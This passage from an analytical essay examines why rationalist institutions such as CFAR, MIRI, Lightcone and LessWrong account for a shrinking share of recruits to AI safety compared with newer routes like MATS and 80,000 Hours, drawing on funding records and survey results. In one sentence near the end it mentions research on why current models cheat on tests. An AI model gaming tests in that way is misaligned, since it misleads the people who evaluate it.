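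CFAR's main workshops stopped for about three years. CFAR tried some experimental workshops in Prague in 2022. *New CFAR Workshop Pilot Program* (Kingsley, 2025) describes a small workshop at a summer camp in June 2025 as CFAR's first such teaching "in a while". CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* reports its first full workshop since 2022 and announces another in Texas for January 2026.

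This is the clearest case of a rationalist channel shrinking. Its effect on recruitment is uncertain, because MIRI said only that the workshops had led to "a good number" of hires. If one participant in ten took a safety job, losing the 2019 programme would have meant about 12 fewer recruits a year, just before the field began growing by more than 200 a year. That would be a real loss for the rationalist community, but would explain very little of the fall in its share.

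### Cuts at Lightcone

Lightcone's budget fell from about $8 million to $3 million a year. Two of its three largest funders, the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, stopped supporting all or part of its work. Lightcone returned about half of its FTX funding and spent the equivalent of another 15% on legal fees. Its head spent most of his energy in 2023 on the legal dispute.

Open Philanthropy withdrew in stages. Of the $2.96 million it gave Lightcone after September 2022, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. In June 2024, Good Ventures, which provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, announced that it would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Lightcone's head understood this to rule out projects involving almost any "rationality community building",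 including LessWrong.

Dustin Moskovitz, who runs Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, explained the decision in comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement. He generally thought the abandoned areas were valuable but hurt effective altruism's reputation. He had limited energy to defend work he wasn't convinced by, and found that the problem grew as Good Ventures funded more areas.

Poor results probably don't explain why the rationalist routes were overtaken. Rough estimates from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey put spending per point of impact at $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Lightcone published these figures while asking for donations, but it also wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was worth funding.

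The cuts came much too late to explain why LessWrong's share fell before 2020, and the site survived them. They could still affect personal contact, since Lightcone also ran offices and events. Its head estimates that a new reader usually needs three or four years of meeting and talking to people before becoming an active contributor to the site. If newcomers to AI safety take about as long, the effect of the 2023 cuts would only now be appearing.

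### Which causes have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for funding as a cause of the newer routes' growth since 2021. The grants are on record, the programmes had more applicants than places, and MATS could calculate how many more fellows a given sum would support. Grants also paid directly for the student groups and courses that brought people to those programmes.

The need for machine-learning skill and the new lab jobs rank next, and they rank equally because both came from the success of deep learning. It led labs to create the jobs and to ask for machine-learning skill. Together they explain why the newer programmes taught people to run experiments and why graduates could find work. Without them, funding might have produced just as many recruits, but far more would have been theorists.

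ChatGPT and the public warnings certainly increased interest in AI safety. Their effect on the number of recruits is less certain, because they increased applications more directly than the number of places for recruits. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of funding, since the same advances in AI that alarmed the public gave donors a reason to spend more. The weakest evidence is that recruiters' choices influenced the mix, which rests mainly on one person's practice and a small survey about a different community.

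The cutbacks at MIRI and CFAR have the best evidence of the causes that would have shrunk rationalist channels. Both organisations describe the cutbacks directly, and the number of workshop places fell as a result. Lightcone's cuts are equally well documented, but LessWrong kept its readers, so any loss of recruits is more speculative. The decline of the old LessWrong before 2018 fits the survey dates better than either set of cuts, but the case for it rests on timing and rough measures of activity.

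MIRI's leaders gave up on their main project partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive before they could finish an alternative to gradient descent. The progress in deep learning that gave machine-learning students a way into AI safety may therefore also have helped to close one of the rationalist routes.

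## What rationalist institutions still contribute to the newer routes

MIRI stopped its workshops, but other rationalist organisations kept working with people who entered the field by the newer routes. Rationalist influence may therefore have moved into those routes rather than being displaced by them. A MATS fellow might work in a building that rationalists run, publish on their forum and learn from a mentor who grew up reading the Sequences.

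To judge whether rationalist institutions still influence the newer routes, it is more useful to look for particular places, posts and people that changed what a newcomer did than to trace the ancestry of ideas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". If that ancestry counted as influence, a doctoral student who had read only "Concrete Problems" would count as a rationalist recruit, and no survey could ever show the rationalist share falling.

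### Lighthaven

Lightcone's largest physical contribution is Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley. Lightcone bought the property, a hotel, for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it, and rents it to conferences and training programmes. In an application for donations on the website Manifund, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that Lighthaven had already housed three MATS cohorts, with more than 100 fellows in total.

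Lightcone Infrastructure opened an office in Berkeley in 2021, where it hoped newcomers would find mentors. Established researchers felt overwhelmed whenever a programme filled the office, and some of the young people idealised them. Lightcone applied what it had learned to Lighthaven, which has separate buildings around a shared courtyard so that fellows can work apart from the resident researchers and still run into them. It also filled Lighthaven with small seating areas, because people at ordinary conferences end up standing in hallways in groups of 20.

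Making it easier to meet people could matter a lot in a field that used to depend on personal contact. In winter 2023–24, when MATS used the whole campus, the median fellow reported making five professional connections and finding five possible collaborators. But many of these could have been other fellows or mentors, whom they would have met wherever the program was held.

MATS had also chosen its fellows before they arrived, so Lighthaven didn't recruit them. In 2025, MATS booked the campus for five months and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of Lighthaven's income. By December, MATS was about to move into its own space, and it still planned its largest cohort so far, 120 fellows, for summer 2026. The campus therefore seems to have been useful but replaceable.

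Icecone, a two-week programme that Lightcone ran in Berkeley in December 2021, had more effect on who entered the field. Lightcone found about 60 promising students through its contacts in student groups and taught them about alignment and rationality. Habryka wrote that many later worked at places such as the UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Safety and MATS, but he gave no number. These people might well say in a survey that a student group brought them into AI safety, even if Icecone persuaded them. MLAB, which Lightcone helped start, also has an influence through ARENA's curriculum that surveys could miss.

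Habryka also claims some credit for Constellation, the Berkeley centre that hosts Anthropic's fellows. He says it adopted much of Lightcone's approach to running an office and controls access to the building with software Lightcone wrote. That may make the office run better, but it doesn't mean the fellows came through a rationalist channel.

### Forum posts and reading lists

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would be harder to replace than physical space. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. Paul Christiano has his own alignment blog, but he published "What Failure Looks Like", one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication.

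A newcomer can publish on the forum without waiting for academic reviewers, though moderators check every first contribution, as *From Paperclips to Bombs* explains. Publishing there helps most with mentors and employers who read the forum. *Against EA community received wisdom* points out that governments rely on peer review whenever they can, so a good post probably does less for someone who wants a job outside the field's own organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

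Some mentors pass forum posts on to people who might never have found them otherwise. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote that he had made everyone he ever mentored study a 2021 post by Andrew Critch, the co-founder of CFAR. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind has repeatedly sent people to a LessWrong post that collects counterarguments to the case for AI risk. Lightcone Infrastructure chose these examples for a fundraising appeal, so they show that the practice exists, not how common it is.

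Students on the machine-learning route in at least one university laboratory have learned from LessWrong, a rationalist forum. David Bau, a well-known professor of interpretability, has used a LessWrong post to introduce students to the subject, according to a Lightcone supporter who watched him do it. The post explains the "logit lens", a way to see which word a language model would choose if it stopped partway through its processing.

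Other reading lists draw more on effective altruism. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who has studied the AI safety community from outside, described its shared books on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. Ahmed named Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and longtermism. All three authors were philosophers at Oxford. Recruits also read blogs, which Ahmed did not name.

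Rationalist writing can also reach people through an EA organisation. *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop, came out in April 2025. Scott Alexander helped write it, and Lightcone designed its website, which had about 5 million visitors that year. 80,000 Hours made a video about the scenario, which accounted for a large part of the time people spent on the organisation's material, according to its next report. A viewer who changed careers because of the video would probably credit 80,000 Hours.

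### Why visitors are a poor measure of recruits

LessWrong grew four- to fivefold between 2017 and 2024, according to its operator's figures, but it started from a low point, with activity in 2016 at about a quarter of its 2015 peak. Activity peaked again in 2023, and 2025 was the site's busiest year yet. Google Analytics recorded almost twice as many users that year as in earlier years, and about 65% more visits and page views. Habryka thought AI agents browsing the site had roughly doubled the apparent increase, so the real rise in users may have been nearer 50%.

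Even an accurate count of LessWrong's users would be a poor measure of recruitment. The site had about 4.2 million users in 2025, while the AI safety field grew by roughly 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025. If all 230 had come through LessWrong, they would be only about one in 18,000 of its users, so the site could gain a million readers while sending fewer people into the field.

Growth in the newer routes can also increase activity on LessWrong, when people who enter through a bootcamp start reading and posting there. A few keen writers can increase it too. In November 2025, 41 people paid to spend a month at Lighthaven writing a post every day, and they produced almost 30% of that month's posts on LessWrong.

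Lightcone Infrastructure partly accepts this. It calls its traffic figures a "sign of life" and says they can't establish a large positive impact. To measure recruitment, it would need to ask new users whether they already work in AI safety, and ask them again a few years later.

### Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated its 2020 survey in 2023 and received about 350 replies. It showed respondents a long list of organisations, writers and programmes and asked which four had helped them most. Lightcone published some of the results, rounded to the nearest five.

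| Influence | People who put it in their top four | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 36% |
| University groups | 90 | 26% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | 20% |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 | 17% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | 13% |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 40 | 11% |
| Lightcone, apart from LessWrong | 15 | 4% |

Some people may have chosen both Yudkowsky and LessWrong, so the two entries together represent between 45 and 85 people, or 13 to 24% of those who replied. This is the best evidence that rationalist writing still mattered to a sizeable minority after the newer routes had begun to grow, though it mattered to far fewer people than 80,000 Hours did.

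The survey has the same weaknesses as the 2020 one, including its bias towards people who had stayed. Eli Rose, whose team ran both surveys, had also worked on grants to Lightcone, but he felt no personal debt to it and could not remember it contributing much to his introduction to AI safety. He still concluded that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had helped a lot to bring people into the field.

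One donor who first heard of AI risk on the original LessWrong expected the site's role to shrink because people could now discuss the subject in so many other places. He still thought its contribution was valuable, but saw it as a smaller share of the total. He compared the site's effects to "(large) drops in a bucket" where they had once been large drops in an eye-dropper.

### The claims of Habryka and Wentworth

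Habryka went much further in his Manifund application, writing that "basically everyone" working on existential risk from AI had had their strategy "majorly influenced" by Lightcone's work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He was asking for up to $1 million, but he also knows the field well. Before 2022, when much of the public discussion took place on those sites, the claim may have been close to true of the people he knew.

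The claim of rationalist influence is much less plausible for the field of 2025, which included civil servants at the EU's AI Office and academics who rarely deal with the Berkeley organisations. It is also hard to disprove, because a strategy can reach someone through a colleague who read the original post. Lightcone Infrastructure cites Matt Clifford, who helped organise Britain's AI safety summit, as a sign of this wider reach. Clifford found that officials and researchers in China listed much the same risks as a LessWrong post would, but he said he didn't know how much of the resemblance was causal.

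A fair test would survey a random sample of people from the staff lists of safety organisations, university groups and government institutes. It would first ask what had changed their plans, without mentioning LessWrong, and then ask whether they had read the site before their first safety job. Even if nearly all of them had, many might have started reading it only after being recruited through another route.

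John Wentworth made a narrower guess, that Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post drew in most newcomers over the following year. He had no obvious financial reason to say so, but he publishes mainly on LessWrong, and by late 2024 Lightcone was supporting him and a few other researchers at Lighthaven. The newcomers who talked to him were probably more interested in Yudkowsky than most newcomers were.

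Their explanations also suggest that they knew about AI safety before reading the post. Someone who says they had thought MIRI was dealing with the problem must already have heard of MIRI. The post may have persuaded those people, but something else introduced them to the subject, perhaps a student group.

MATS and the organisers of the introductory course could test Wentworth's guess by searching their 2022 applications for mentions of the post and checking whether applications rose after it appeared in April. Applications from the seven months before ChatGPT's release would be the most useful, because later applicants had many other reasons to worry about AI. If few of the earlier applicants mentioned the post, Wentworth's estimate would look far too high.

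### A study of the field's epistemic culture

Ahmed is also the lead author of *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which treats the overlapping communities around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as Ahmed's collaborators. The team had no stake in LessWrong's reputation, so its support for the idea that rationalist influence continues carries some weight.

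The researchers started with the FTX Future Fund's grants. They looked at what disciplines people in the field came from, what they read and how they found one another. The study covers web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls it an ethnography, a description of a community based on observing what its members do.

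The study opens with an imaginary computer-science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about AI. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. This person's degree and job fit the machine-learning route, but the community shaped their main decisions. If such careers are common, records of degrees and jobs will not show much of the older communities' influence.

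Ahmed also told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that forum users sometimes advised one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Recruits to such a project might not know which community had reached them and might therefore be unable to report it in a survey.

A researcher who came from machine learning could object that the study began with a list of FTX grants, which will mostly lead to people whom effective altruists wanted to fund. Ahmed acknowledged to Hendrix that some recipients were computer-science professors who saw the money as an ordinary grant and used it to get out of teaching for a term. The study could also easily miss a doctoral student who publishes at NeurIPS and never posts on a forum, so it can't show how many such people there are.

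The same researcher might reject the values the study attributes to the field. Someone who studies why today's models cheat on tests may care mostly about today's models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the study's statement that safety practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events as an example of defining AI safety too narrowly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the study's description to people in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance, and describes them all as committed to addressing long-term and catastrophic risk, though a newly hired engineer may not be.

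Disagreement among experts is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who were more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. But people can argue constantly and still belong to one community, and forums exist partly for argument. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, accepts that there is a community but thinks nobody can define it precisely, because its members need to share only a set of worries.

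Ahmed's own position matters too. Ahmed told Overthink that many researchers regard this kind of work as pseudoscientific and fearmongering. The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday whose editors wanted to publish papers critical of the industry. Contributors reviewed one another's work in what one editor called a "supportive" process. A sceptical machine-learning reviewer might have asked for a sample that didn't begin with FTX.

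The study is also getting old, since it describes the period around 2022 and 2023 and the field changes fast. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023. Since then, more people have been able to build a career in AI safety without a grant from anyone close to effective altruism.
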